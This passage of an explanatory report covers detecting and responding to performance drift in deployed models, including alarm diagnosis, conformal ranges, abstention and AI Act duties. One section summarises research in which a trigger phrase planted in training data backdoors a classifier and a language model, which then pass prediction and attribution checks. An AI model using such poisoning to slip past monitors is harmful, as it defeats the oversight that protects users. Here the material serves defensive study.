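minus a small allowance at each step, where e is the current squared forecast error, capped at a limit, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of such errors in normal operation. They first assume that the errors are independent and identically distributed. They then prove that the guaranteed average run length survives under a weaker condition, which is that the expression above averages zero at every step, whatever has just happened.

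A glucose forecaster whose errors are predictably larger after meals violates even this weaker condition. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos argue that a well-trained model captures the patterns in the data and leaves nearly independent noise. In a simulation, their monitor detected a moving target's change of course after about 20 steps, with no false alarms. But the predictor used the correct equations of motion, so its normal errors were close to independent noise. Han and colleagues measured strongly dependent errors on real streams, even from capable forecasting models.

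A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing slightly more than a point forecast. Arnold and colleagues treat a few quantiles as a partial disclosure of the full distribution and show how to test them. If the glucose forecasts also included a level that the next reading should exceed 10% of the time, each reading above that level would be an event with a stated probability of 10%, and the bet on 20% would work unchanged. Even stating that the point forecast is a median would help, because half of the readings should then fall above it. A bettor could then detect forecasts that are consistently too low or too high, but not errors that have doubled in size in both directions.

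## Explaining an alarm

When the hospital's monitor raises an alarm, staff have strong evidence that the error rate has passed 15%, but they don't know why. According to *Explainable AI signal diagnosis for AI-based statistical process monitoring* (2025), a conference abstract, research on AI-based monitoring often ignores how to find the cause of an alarm, which makes it hard for operators to plan a response.

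### What each person needs to know

An engineer has to find the part of the system that needs repair. If several things have changed, it helps to know how many percentage points of the rise each one accounts for.

A clinician needs to know which patients the model is now getting wrong, and whether it is overestimating or underestimating their risk. If it is missing deterioration in high-risk patients, the ward can return to scoring them manually before anyone has found the cause.

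An alarm concerns an error rate, so it can't show a patient whether the model was wrong about them. Suppose the model used to be wrong about 25% of high-risk patients and is now wrong about 45%. That is about 20 more errors per 100 of these patients, but the figures don't show which errors are the additional ones. The hospital can tell patients whether they belong to the affected group and period, and can review their cases.

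An inspector checks the operator as well as the model, and so will want to see the limit the hospital set in advance, the likely date of the change, the date of the alarm, and the evidence for any cause the hospital reports. An explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, which concerns a single decision, would contain none of this.

### Dividing up the rise from 10% to 25%

Suppose the hospital sorts its patients into two groups and finds the following.

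| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of low-risk patients | 75% | 50% |
| Share of high-risk patients | 25% | 50% |
| Error rate for low-risk patients | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate for high-risk patients | 25% | 45% |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 25% |

The mix of patients has changed, and so has the relationship between high-risk patients' data and their outcomes. To divide the 15 points between these two changes, an analyst can make them one at a time on paper. Changing the mix first gives

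0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%

so the mix accounts for 5 points and the changed relationship for the remaining 10. Changing the relationship first gives

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 45% = 15%

so now the relationship accounts for 5 points and the mix for 10.

Both calculations are correct. Each change alone would have added 5 points. The remaining 5 points arise only because the hospital gained high-risk patients just as the model got worse at predicting their outcomes. Each calculation attributes those 5 points to whichever change the analyst makes second.

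The Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, averages each player's contribution over every possible order of joining. Here it assigns 7.5 points to each change. This is a reasonable convention for sharing the joint points, but it doesn't predict the effect of a repair. If the hospital had money for only one repair, restoring either the old mix or the old relationship would lower the error rate by 10 points, from 25% to 15%.

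The calculation also treats the new error rates as exact, but three days after the change, the hospital has seen only 150 new patients. Even if it knows the old rates perfectly, the 10 points that the first order assigns to the relationship could plausibly be anything from 4 to 16. Cases collected up to the alarm tend to overstate the rise, because an alarm is more likely during an unlucky run of errors.

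WATCH labels an alarm as an input shift or a relationship shift but does not divide the points between the two. The next three methods are designed to do this when each patient is described by dozens of measurements instead of one risk group.

### Comparing cases that occur in both periods

An analyst can compare the old and new relationships only for kinds of patient who appear in both periods. If the hospital has just opened a children's ward, it has no earlier results for children. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore make the comparison on a shared distribution, an artificial mix of patients that gives the most weight to those common in both periods. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of patients of type x, the shared frequency is proportional to

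p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

For the hospital, this gives a mix of about 64% low-risk and 36% high-risk patients. The analyst then goes from the old error rate to the new one in three steps:

1. Change the old mix to the shared mix, keeping the old relationship. The error rate rises from 10% to 12.1%.
2. Change the relationship, keeping the shared mix. It rises to 19.3%.
3. Change the shared mix to the new mix, keeping the new relationship. It rises to 25%.

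The steps account for 2.1, 7.1 and 5.7 points. When patients have many measurements, Cai and colleagues use a classifier to reweight both samples toward the shared mix, much as WATCH reweights its reference cases. The method needs outcomes from both periods, but only enough new ones to evaluate the model, far fewer than retraining would need.

The remedy depends on which step is large. A large first step means that hard but familiar cases have become more common, so retraining on reweighted old data may be enough. A large second step may require newly labeled data or a variable that the model lacks. A large third step suggests that the model does poorly on cases that were rare or absent in training, so the operator should collect more of them.

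In the hospital's case, the third step misleadingly suggests that the new patients are unfamiliar, although a quarter of the old patients were high-risk. The step is large partly because it uses the new error rates and so includes some of the joint effect. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two mix steps can be arbitrary and advise treating them as similar in practice. The results also depend slightly on how the shared mix is defined. Using the smaller of the two frequencies would attribute 6.7 points to the relationship instead of 7.1.

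The method identified the correct cause in tests where the researchers had introduced it themselves. They trained a model to predict employment from West Virginia census data, leaving out education, and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relationship between the model's inputs and employment. Adding education to the model raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

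Two other tests used training data with a distorted age distribution. In the first, the data contained only people aged 25 or under. The third step was the largest, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. In the second, the data contained too many young people. The first step grew, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

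They also examined a technique that trains an image model so that its representations of old and new satellite photographs are hard to tell apart. It reduced the loss due to changes in the mix of representations, but the relationship between those representations and land use became much less stable, so the model did no better overall. An operator who watched only the inputs to the final layer would have thought the technique worked.

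### Shapley attribution over a causal graph

A division into mix and relationship may be too coarse for an engineer who has to choose between checking the laboratory feed and the admissions policy. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the change more finely with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In a hospital, for example, arrows might run from age to vital signs, and from both to deterioration. The graph splits the joint distribution into one part per variable:

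P(age) × P(vital signs | age) × P(deterioration | age, vital signs)

Each part is a player in Shapley's game. For every combination of parts, the method reweights the old cases to estimate how the model would perform if only those parts had changed. A part's share is its average effect when added to combinations of the others. The shares add up to the total change in performance, and a part that has not changed gets zero.

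The method rests on three assumptions:

1. The analyst knows the graph, and has recorded every variable in it.
2. The parts can change independently of each other.
3. No value occurs in the new data that was impossible in the old data, given its causes.

The attribution depends most on the first assumption. Suppose infection causes fever and infections become more common. Fevers then become more common too, although infection produces fever in the same way as before. If the graph's arrow runs from infection to fever, the analyst attributes the whole change to the infection rate. If the arrow is reversed, the analyst finds that fevers have become more common and that a larger share of them occur with an infection, and divides the change between the two. Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical example in which two processes with opposite arrows produce the same rise in a model's error but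 require different attributions. Analysts generally can't tell which way an arrow points from observational data alone, so the graph has to come from medical knowledge or an experiment.

Their main case study used US intensive-care records. They trained a model to predict death on patients from four hospitals in the Midwest and tested it on 250 patients from four in the South. They first removed many older patients from the Midwestern data so that the drop in performance would have a known cause. The Brier score, where lower is better, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When they trained a new model with additional older patients from the Midwest, performance in the South improved by 10.8%. This worked better than retraining on the Southern patients, alone or combined with the Midwestern ones, because there were so few Southern patients.

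The result shows that the method can detect a planted shift and suggest a useful repair. It doesn't establish that 29.5% is accurate, because nobody knows the true share and the graph came partly from an algorithm that infers causes from data. In a second study, on tumor images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the accuracy loss between sites to differences in the images rather than in how pathologists labeled them. That agrees with earlier findings on the same images.

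### A decomposition without a known graph

Few hospitals have a causal graph they trust. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, require only that the analyst separate baseline variables, such as age and sex, from the rest, such as diagnoses. Their method first changes the distribution of the baseline variables, then that of the other inputs given the baseline, then that of the outcome given all the inputs. Because this order is fixed, the method would assign 5 points to the mix and 10 to the relationship in the hospital example.

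The table shows how the method used affects the answer for the same 15 points.

| Method | Points due to the mix | Points due to the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first, as in Feng and colleagues | 5 | 10 |
| Relationship first | 10 | 5 |
| Shapley average, as in Zhang and colleagues | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Shared distribution, as in Cai and colleagues | 7.9 | 7.1 |

The second level of the method ranks individual variables. Without a graph, nobody knows what a change in one diagnosis would have done to the others, so the analyst has to guess. For inputs, the guess is that the chosen variables changed first and the others followed from them as they used to. For outcomes, it is that the new risk depends on the old risk, the baseline variables and the chosen ones. The method then scores each guess by how well it reproduces the pattern of losses across different kinds of patient:

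score = 1 − E[(Δₛ − Δ)²] / E[Δ²]

Here Δ is the actual change in error rate for a kind of patient, and Δₛ is the guessed change. Suppose the error rate rose by 20 percentage points for half of patients and not at all for the other half, and the guessed rises are 15 and 5 points. The guess then scores 1 − 25/200 = 0.875. A Shapley average over many sets of variables gives each variable its share of the score.

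A guess that doesn't fit gets a low score, which protects the analyst from some false leads. In one simulation, only one of two linked inputs had really changed. Feng and colleagues' method ranked the changed input first, while three older methods gave more importance to the other. The new method also provides confidence intervals, but it requires every kind of new patient to have appeared in the old data, and it can't rank the baseline variables.

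In the first case study, a model that predicted hospital readmission was 70% accurate for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the inputs. Comparing averages did not isolate the cause, because nearly every variable differed between the two groups. The new method singled out two diagnoses, one for conditions caused by drugs or toxins and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

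The second model predicted who had public health insurance. Its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because the relationship between the input variables and coverage differed between the two states. The most important variable was annual income, which differences in the cost of living may explain. The confidence intervals were too wide to rank the other variables, or to order the top two diagnoses in the first study.

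Both studies used thousands of labeled cases from each population. The readmission study had 3,750, and the example hospital would need 75 days after a change to collect that many. A monitor can detect a rise to 25% within three days, so a hospital may have to act on a rough division into mix and relationship long before it can rank individual variables.

Most of these case studies compare places or groups of people, so it is obvious which cases belong on each side of the comparison. But after an alarm, the analyst has to estimate when the change happened. If half the cases in the "after" sample came from before the change, the measured rise would be 7.5 points instead of 15, and the error rate for high-risk patients would appear as 38% instead of 45%.

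### Monitoring feature attributions

Shapley's rule can also divide a single prediction among its inputs. If the model gives a patient a risk of 30% and the average risk is 10%, the rule might attribute 12 of the extra 20 points to lactate and 8 to age. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) monitor how these attributions change. They compute attributions for a sample of earlier cases and a sample of new ones, then train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. An AUROC near 0.5 means the model is using its inputs much as before. If the AUROC is higher, the classifier's coefficients show which inputs' attributions have changed most.

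In one experiment, two previously independent inputs became slightly correlated (0.2), while each kept its own distribution. Separate tests on each input detected no change in 50,000 cases, but tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ because the model relied on the product of the two inputs. A similar change would occur in a hospital if fast pulses and low blood pressures each stayed as common as before but occurred together in more patients.

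Attributions can also show changes that don't appear in the predictions. Suppose a model adds two inputs, and the first rises while the second falls by the same amount. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the attributions show both changes. When Mougan and colleagues shifted an input unrelated to the outcome, the attributions stayed the same, so the monitor avoided an unnecessary alarm.

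The advantage over input monitoring is narrower than these examples suggest. A test that examines all the inputs together can also detect the new correlation, as Mougan and colleagues' comparison shows. They measured sensitivity on fixed samples, not detection delay. A more sensitive test should usually need fewer cases to detect a change, but these experiments don't establish how many days sooner it would raise an alarm.

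In one test, a model trained on 2014 census records from California predicted who had a commute longer than 20 minutes in other places in 2018. The attributions differed most in Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status. An engineer can see from this where the model behaves differently, but not whether its predictions there are worse.

Like other tests that use only inputs and outputs, this monitor can't detect a pure relationship shift, because a fixed model that receives the same inputs produces the same attributions. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In a later thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) applies the approach before predictions reach users, when no outcomes exist yet. He also uses it to test whether a model treats social groups differently, which doesn't depend on outcomes.

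Attributions can also change while performance remains good. Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral (2026), in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, predict each period's typical attribution from its recent history and use an index to measure how far the actual value differs from the prediction. In their simulation, attributions jumped whenever the data changed, but the AUROC never fell below 0.93, partly because the training data had included every kind of change. They present the index as a way to locate instability and don't claim it finds causes. A hospital should therefore treat a change in attributions as a reason to check outcomes.

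### Searching for failing subgroups

The clinician wants to know which patients the model fails on. Computing the error rate for every subgroup and looking at the worst will reliably flag failures that aren't real.

Suppose nothing has changed and the model is wrong 10% of the time for everyone. The hospital records 20 yes-or-no characteristics, such as diabetes or recent surgery. Each pair of characteristics divides patients into four groups, which makes 760 groups in total. If each group contains 20 patients, it has a 4.3% chance of at least five errors, a rate of 25% or more. The hospital should therefore expect about 33 groups to have error rates this high by chance, and someone could probably think of a medical reason for each.

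The strict correction divides the permitted false-alarm probability among the groups. To keep the overall chance of a false discovery at 5%, the hospital would need to see at least nine errors among a group's 20 patients before flagging it. A group with a true error rate of 25% would reach nine errors only 4% of the time, so the hospital would miss most real failures. A more practical approach is to search one set of patients for the worst group, then test only that group on new patients. If the group has five patients a day, collecting 100 new cases would take 20 days.

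*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes SHIFT, a method that replaces the many tests with one broad test for each type of shift. Before looking at the data, a domain expert chooses the smallest group size that matters and the largest tolerable loss of performance. For both relationship shifts and input shifts, the null hypothesis is that the shift has not caused any group above that size to lose more than the tolerated amount. Rejecting it means concluding that at least one group has lost more. This takes less data than finding every affected patient, and it can reveal harm that an average conceals.

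If the first test finds a problem, SHIFT tests whether a change in just a few variables could explain it. A variable stays on the list of possible explanations unless the test rules it out, so a long list may only mean that the sample was too small to rule out much. Singh and colleagues leave it to a human expert to decide which of the listed variables are real causes. SHIFT describes the affected group with a separate set of simple rules, and the hospital should check that description on new patients before changing care.

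### Can monitoring predictions certify explanations?

All the monitors so far judge a model by its inputs, predictions and outcomes, or by attributions computed from them. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that good predictions can never establish that a model is making them for sound reasons. They prove that, for any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and 0.5, there are two models, a test distribution and a later live distribution for which three things hold:

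1. Every check based on inputs, outcomes and predictions from the test distribution gives both models the same result.
2. The first model has an explanation fidelity of 1, and the second has at most 1 − β.
3. In live use, the second model's accuracy is lower by at least γ.

Suppose a hospital's records include a field for patients transferred from another hospital, and no test patient was a transfer. Two models are identical except that one does not use this field and the other gives it a huge weight. They make the same prediction for every test patient, so no measure of accuracy or calibration on the test data can distinguish them. When transfers begin to arrive, the second model fails. In a simulation of this kind, the sound model was 82% accurate in live use and the flawed one was 41% accurate.

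The theorem assumes that the evidence comes from before the change and that the checks use only cases drawn from the test distribution. A second theorem covers inputs that are not completely inactive but vary only slightly during testing. In the accompanying simulation, the results of the checks remained nearly the same.

The strongest supporting experiment used 30,066 messages from Telegram channels to train and test a model that predicts which messages people will forward widely. The researchers planted a rare phrase in some of the widely forwarded training messages, so the model learned to treat the phrase as a sign of popularity. An attacker who added the phrase to other messages could get 88% of them classified as popular, compared with 28% when the model was trained without the planted examples. The model's prediction sets still contained the right answer about 90% of the time, and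 its measured accuracy rose from 73% to 89%.

The model's attributions moved toward the planted phrase, but the compromised model would still have passed certification. The researchers' measure of change in the attributions rose from 0.10 to 0.18, and their certification limit was 0.20. In a similar experiment on a language model, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time. Neither the prediction checks nor the attributions revealed it, because the researchers computed attributions only on text without the trigger phrase.

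Much of the best reply comes from Shakhovska and colleagues, who state that a monitor which sees data from live use falls outside the theorem. Once transferred patients arrive and their outcomes are known, the flawed model's errors are visible. If the hospital's error rate rose to 59%, as in the simulation, the bettor who stakes 0.784 against the 15% limit would reach a wealth of 100 after about 18 predictions. A tester who can submit invented patients would expose the difference between the two models sooner, without access to their weights, by switching the transfer field on and comparing their outputs. This fails when an attacker has chosen a secret phrase, because there are too many phrases to try.

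Shakhovska and colleagues define fidelity as the similarity between a model's pattern of sensitivity to its inputs and a reference pattern. An explanation that truthfully reported the flawed model's huge weight on transfers would therefore have low fidelity. The certificate checks whether the model works in the expected way, which requires a trusted reference. The type of explanation also matters, because the Shapley attributions that Mougan and colleagues monitor would miss the hidden weight, as the accuracy tests did. In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, and that difference is zero for a field that is always zero.

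The theorem is correct, and it gives a good reason to inspect a model's weights before release when an attacker may have tampered with its training or when a first failure would be intolerable. It does not show that explanations can replace outcome monitoring. Inspecting the weights would reveal the dependence on transfers, but it wouldn't detect a new treatment guideline that made a previously sound dependence wrong.

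### Attribution is not proof of cause

A decomposition divides a change in performance among the variables that the hospital happened to record. With different records, the same rise can get a different explanation. Suppose the high-risk group really consists of two kinds of patient, and the model has always been wrong about 15% of the first kind and 65% of the second. Before the change, one in five high-risk patients was of the second kind, which gives

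0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 65% = 25%

Afterwards three in five patients were, which gives an overall rate of 45%. Every method above will report a changed relationship if the hospital doesn't record the difference between patients. With that difference recorded, the whole 15-point rise can be attributed to the mix of patients. In the Maryland experiment, the relationship likewise appeared to change because education was left out.

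Even with complete records, an attribution only gives an investigator a lead. If lactate accounts for six points, that could reflect sicker patients, a new analyzer that reads too high, or a rule that sends more samples from one ward. To tell these apart, the hospital needs evidence from outside the model. It could retest stored blood samples on the old analyzer, or compare a ward that received the new one with a ward that did not. The timing of the rise can rule out some explanations, but hospitals often introduce several changes in the same week.

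The best evidence for the cause of an alarm comes from reversing the suspected cause while keeping everything else the same. If the hospital puts the old analyzer back in half its wards, chosen at random, and the error rate falls only there, the new analyzer is very likely responsible. An improvement after retraining is weaker evidence, because a retrained model can learn to compensate for an analyzer that reads too high. The predictions will then improve while clinicians continue to treat patients based on wrong lactate levels.

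## Responding to an alarm

Until staff know what caused an alarm, they should prefer responses they can undo, because the alarm may be false and a repair aimed at the wrong cause can introduce a second fault.

The table lists seven responses, from easiest to hardest to reverse. The costs are based on the assumptions that a nurse needs ten minutes to score a patient by hand and that manual scores are wrong for 14% of patients.

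| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Cost to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of every prediction | The alarm alone | About eight hours of nursing time a day |
| Wider uncertainty | Outcomes fall outside the predicted ranges too often | Less informative predictions |
| Abstention for some patients | Errors cluster in a group that staff can identify | About four hours a day if the group includes half the patients |
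| Simpler fallback for everyone | Errors are widespread, and the fallback works on current patients | About eight hours a day, plus two extra errors a day if the alarm was false |
| Recalibration | Risks are consistently too high or too low, but the ranking of patients is sound | Days or weeks of outcomes, and retesting of every system that uses the score |
| Retraining | Outcomes now depend on the inputs in a different way, and the change looks lasting | A month or more of new outcomes, then validation and perhaps a new legal assessment |
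| Withdrawal | Repairs have failed, or staff can't contain the risk | The whole benefit of the model |

Human review is easy to start and stop, but it may protect patients less than it seems to. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when they saw a biased model's predictions than when they didn't. A nurse who reviews a suspect model should therefore score the patient before looking at the model's output.

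### Adaptive conformal inference

A predictor that gives ranges can stay useful during a shift if its ranges widen as its errors grow. Suppose that every five minutes a glucose forecaster gives a range that should contain the next reading 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal prediction makes the range wide enough to cover 90% of past errors. When glucose becomes harder to predict, new errors are larger than past ones, so the ranges miss more than 10% of readings.

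Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed 10% with a working level α(t) that responds to each result:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and "miss" is 1 if the reading fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The next range covers a share 1 − α(t+1) of past errors. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so one miss in ten readings leaves it unchanged. If 30% of ranges start to miss, the level falls by 0.002 per reading on average. At that pace it drops from 0.1 to 0.05 in 25 readings, or about two hours, though the fall slows as the wider ranges miss less often.

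The method corrects itself at both extremes. If the working level falls below 0, the range includes every possible value and can't miss, so the level rises again. If it passes 1, the range is empty and must miss, so the level falls. Because the level can never move far outside these limits, the average miss rate after T steps satisfies

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting level. For a start at 0.1, the bound is about 9 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.9 after 10,000. The glucose forecaster would reach those totals in 3.5 and 35 days. A predictor that makes 50 predictions a day would need 20 and 200 days.

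The bound requires no assumption about the data, so it holds even when errors come in runs. Most of the 9 points also lie below the target miss rate, which is harmless. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) gives a one-sided bound for a forecaster that starts at the target. With these settings, the forecaster can never have more than 11 misses beyond the number the target allows, so its miss rate after 1,000 steps is at most 11.1%.

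Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target of 90% coverage and a step size of 0.005. They showed results for four stocks on which a version with a fixed level had clearly failed. For example, its ranges failed to cover the volatility of the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Over two-year windows, the adaptive version's coverage varied no more than chance would explain.

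Later comparisons broadly agree. In simulations with an abrupt shift, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that adaptive conformal inference restored 90% coverage while the standard method did not. *OmniST* (2026), a forecasting system for sensor networks, held its coverage most reliably when it combined the adaptive update with errors from a recent window, but this widened its ranges.

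Coverage can be slow to recover after a distribution shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) measured coverage over the latest 250 steps after a simulated shift. Existing online methods were slow to adapt, while a version with a retrospective correction kept coverage close to 90%.

A larger step size speeds up recovery but makes the ranges less stable, even when nothing has changed. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) explain why in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. A perfect forecaster with a 10% chance of missing at each step would have about 1,000 misses in 10,000 steps, with the total typically varying by about 30 by chance. The adaptive method allows at most 11 misses above 1,000. To stay within that limit, it has to widen the ranges after an unlucky run of misses, even if they were already correct.

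Gui and colleagues prove that this drawback is unavoidable for any method that keeps the long-run average much closer to its target than chance would. With a looser constraint, they get stable ranges by using ordinary conformal prediction and intervening only when the constraint is about to be violated.

Wider ranges limit the damage from a shift but don't restore the forecaster's accuracy. If the ranges double in width and still contain 90% of readings, a coverage monitor won't raise an alarm, even though the forecasts have become much less useful for choosing an insulin dose. The operator should therefore also set an alarm on the width or the working level.

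### Failures that average coverage can hide

Coverage can average 90% while one group gets much worse ranges. Suppose 10% of glucose readings come shortly after a meal. If the ranges contain 45% of those readings and 95% of the rest, the overall coverage is

0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 95% = 90%

The adaptive method detects nothing to correct. The operator could keep a separate working level for readings after meals, but the level for a small group adapts slowly. A group with five predictions a day takes 200 days to reach 1,000 steps.

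A long run of correct ranges can also offset a run of misses in the overall miss rate. Suppose glucose is so steady that 400 ranges in a row contain the next reading. Over those 33 hours, the working level climbs from 0.1 to 0.5, so the ranges cover only half of past errors. If glucose then starts to swing more than ever before, the next 56 ranges can all miss before the level falls below 0. The wearer gets nearly five hours of wrong ranges, but the miss rate for the whole episode is only 12%.

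Fang proves that if the data may shift without restriction, no method with finite ranges can guarantee that each range has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, because the forecaster issues the range before anyone sees the shift. A method can still control the average chance of a miss, either since the start or over a recent window.

Fang's version adds to the count of misses a margin for chance and a reserve for the misses that occur before the ranges adapt. With high probability, the average then stays below the target at every moment, but the ranges are wider. The extra width gradually disappears if the average is taken over the whole record or over a window that lengthens fast enough, but it remains if the window has a fixed length, such as a week.

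### Abstention and fallback

For the hospital's yes-or-no model, a set that contains both "deteriorates" and "does not deteriorate" is the equivalent of a very wide range. The model is in effect abstaining, and a nurse can score the patient by hand instead.

Abstention works best when the errors cluster. In the two-group example from the explanation of the alarm, the model is wrong about 5% of the 25 low-risk patients each day and 45% of the 25 high-risk ones. If manual scores are wrong for 14% of either group, the hospital can expect:

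- 12.5 errors a day if it keeps using the model for everyone
- 7 errors a day if it scores everyone by hand
- 4.75 errors a day if the model abstains for high-risk patients only

The last option produces slightly fewer errors than the model's normal five a day and takes half the nursing time of manual scoring. It depends on identifying the right group, which takes more data than detecting the overall rise.

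A model can also learn to abstain case by case, but caution has a price. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study a stream of ordinary cases into which an adversary may insert any number of strange ones. An abstention counts against the model only if the case was ordinary. They prove that even for some very simple prediction tasks, and for any number c between 0 and 1, an adversary can force any learner into one of two failures over T cases:

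at least Tᶜ / 32 wrong predictions, or at least T¹⁻ᶜ / 2 needless abstentions, on average

With T = 10,000 and c = 1/2, a learner that makes fewer than about three wrong predictions on average must make at least 50 needless abstentions on average. Reducing the permitted number of wrong predictions tenfold raises that minimum to 500. Yu and Blanchard also give an algorithm that keeps both kinds of error to a shrinking share of all cases and needs no advance information about what ordinary cases look like.

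Their result covers only strange inputs. They assume outcomes always follow one fixed rule, an assumption that a relationship shift would violate. They also set no penalty for abstaining on a strange case, whereas each such abstention takes ten minutes of a nurse's time at the hospital.

If errors are widespread or nobody can find the affected group, the hospital can score everyone by hand. This prevents 5.5 errors a day if the model's error rate is 25%, but adds two a day if the alarm was false and the rate is still 10%. Assuming the switch lasts equally long in both cases, it reduces errors on average if the alarm has more than a 27% chance of being genuine (2 / 7.5). Before switching, the hospital should check the manual score on recent patients. If a faulty laboratory analyzer caused the alarm and the manual score uses the same results, the manual score may be unreliable too.

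### Recalibration, retraining and withdrawal

Recalibration changes the model's predicted risks but not its ranking of patients. Suppose the model assigns a 40% risk to each of 100 patients and only 20 deteriorate. If the predictions were right, about 40 would have deteriorated, give or take five, so the model is overestimating the risk. Lowering these predictions to 20% makes them match the observed rate. Recalibration doesn't help if the model no longer ranks the patients in danger above the others.

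Even a correct recalibration can make other systems perform worse. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital where one model estimates surgical risk and another monitors patients on the ward. The ward model uses looser alert thresholds for patients with low surgical risk, to spare staff unnecessary alarms. When the supplier recalibrates the first model on newer patients, its scores improve, but the ward model may get worse because nobody has tested it with the new scores. The hospital should therefore list every system that uses a score before it lets anyone adjust that score.

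Retraining makes sense when the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed permanently. At 50 patients a day, the hospital needs 30 days to collect 1,500 new cases, and another 30 days for the last outcomes if the model predicts 30-day survival. The hospital must keep some of these cases out of training to test the new model. If the error rate on 500 test cases is 10%, its standard error is 1.3 percentage points. The ward needs a safe temporary arrangement throughout this process, and the monitor needs new reference scores for the new model.

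In everyday speech, withdrawing a model means ending its use, at least until someone has fixed and retested it. *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the AI Act, defines "withdrawal" more narrowly, as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Taking a system out of service, or disabling it where deployers already have it, counts as a "recall". A hospital that switches off its own copy is suspending use, which deployers must do when the system may present a risk.

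### Models that update themselves

Some models repair themselves through test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts its parameters to each new batch of inputs before the outcomes are known, for example by making its predictions on that batch more confident. This can keep the model accurate when the inputs shift, but it can also ruin the model without any visible sign.

Schirmer and colleagues designed their confidence-based monitor for such models. It tracks the average error of whichever version was running at each step and compares that average with the original version's error before release, plus a margin. Since outcomes are missing, the monitor flags cases where the model's confidence is low.

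Updates can change what "unsure" means. Suppose the original model's errors mostly had a stated uncertainty above 30%. If an update makes the model more confident about everything, the same errors may now have an uncertainty of 15%, and a fixed threshold would flag none of them. The monitor therefore repeats three steps:

1. After each update, run the new version on a stored set of cases with known outcomes.
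2. Choose the uncertainty threshold that best separates right from wrong predictions on those cases.
3. Estimate the live error rate from the share of live cases above the threshold, with the same kind of correction for false flags that Amoukou and colleagues use, and compare it with the limit.

Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods with 1,000 stored cases, a margin of five percentage points and a permitted false-alarm probability of 20%. On very noisy images, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every method. It also raised an alarm when a model that classified school yearbook portraits moved on to portraits from later years. It raised no alarm on unaltered images, or on satellite images where the error rose but remained within the limit.

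When the noise increased gradually, adaptation delayed unacceptable error but didn't prevent it. The alarm then came soon after the one from a monitor with access to the true outcomes. Simply averaging the model's stated uncertainty detected the failure in only one comparison.

Another experiment made a model fail on purpose by letting it learn too fast. The model soon assigned every image to the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. This is encouraging because the monitor detected the failure while relying on the failed model's own outputs. For methods that adapt only a model's final layer, however, the uncertainty estimates varied too little between cases to be useful. A case's distance from the model's typical example of a class was better at separating errors from correct predictions.

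The stored cases reflect the old relationship between inputs and outcomes, so the monitor can miss a shift in that relationship. Operators also can't confirm the monitor's main assumption without collecting some outcomes. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one, and suggest limiting the average run length instead.

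The operator would naturally respond to an alarm here by returning to the original version, so it should keep a frozen copy ready. The hospital can also test each update on the stored cases before using it on the ward. It should check both the error rate and the share of deteriorating patients flagged, because a collapsed model that never issues a warning can still have an error rate that looks normal.

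### When a repair becomes a regulated change

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This assessment determines whether the system meets the Act's high-risk requirements. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, which reproduces the provision, the system needs a new assessment even if only the current deployer will keep using it.

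According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a model that is exempt because it was already on the market becomes subject to the full set of duties, including a conformity assessment, if its design changes significantly. Human review or a switch to manual scoring does not change the design.

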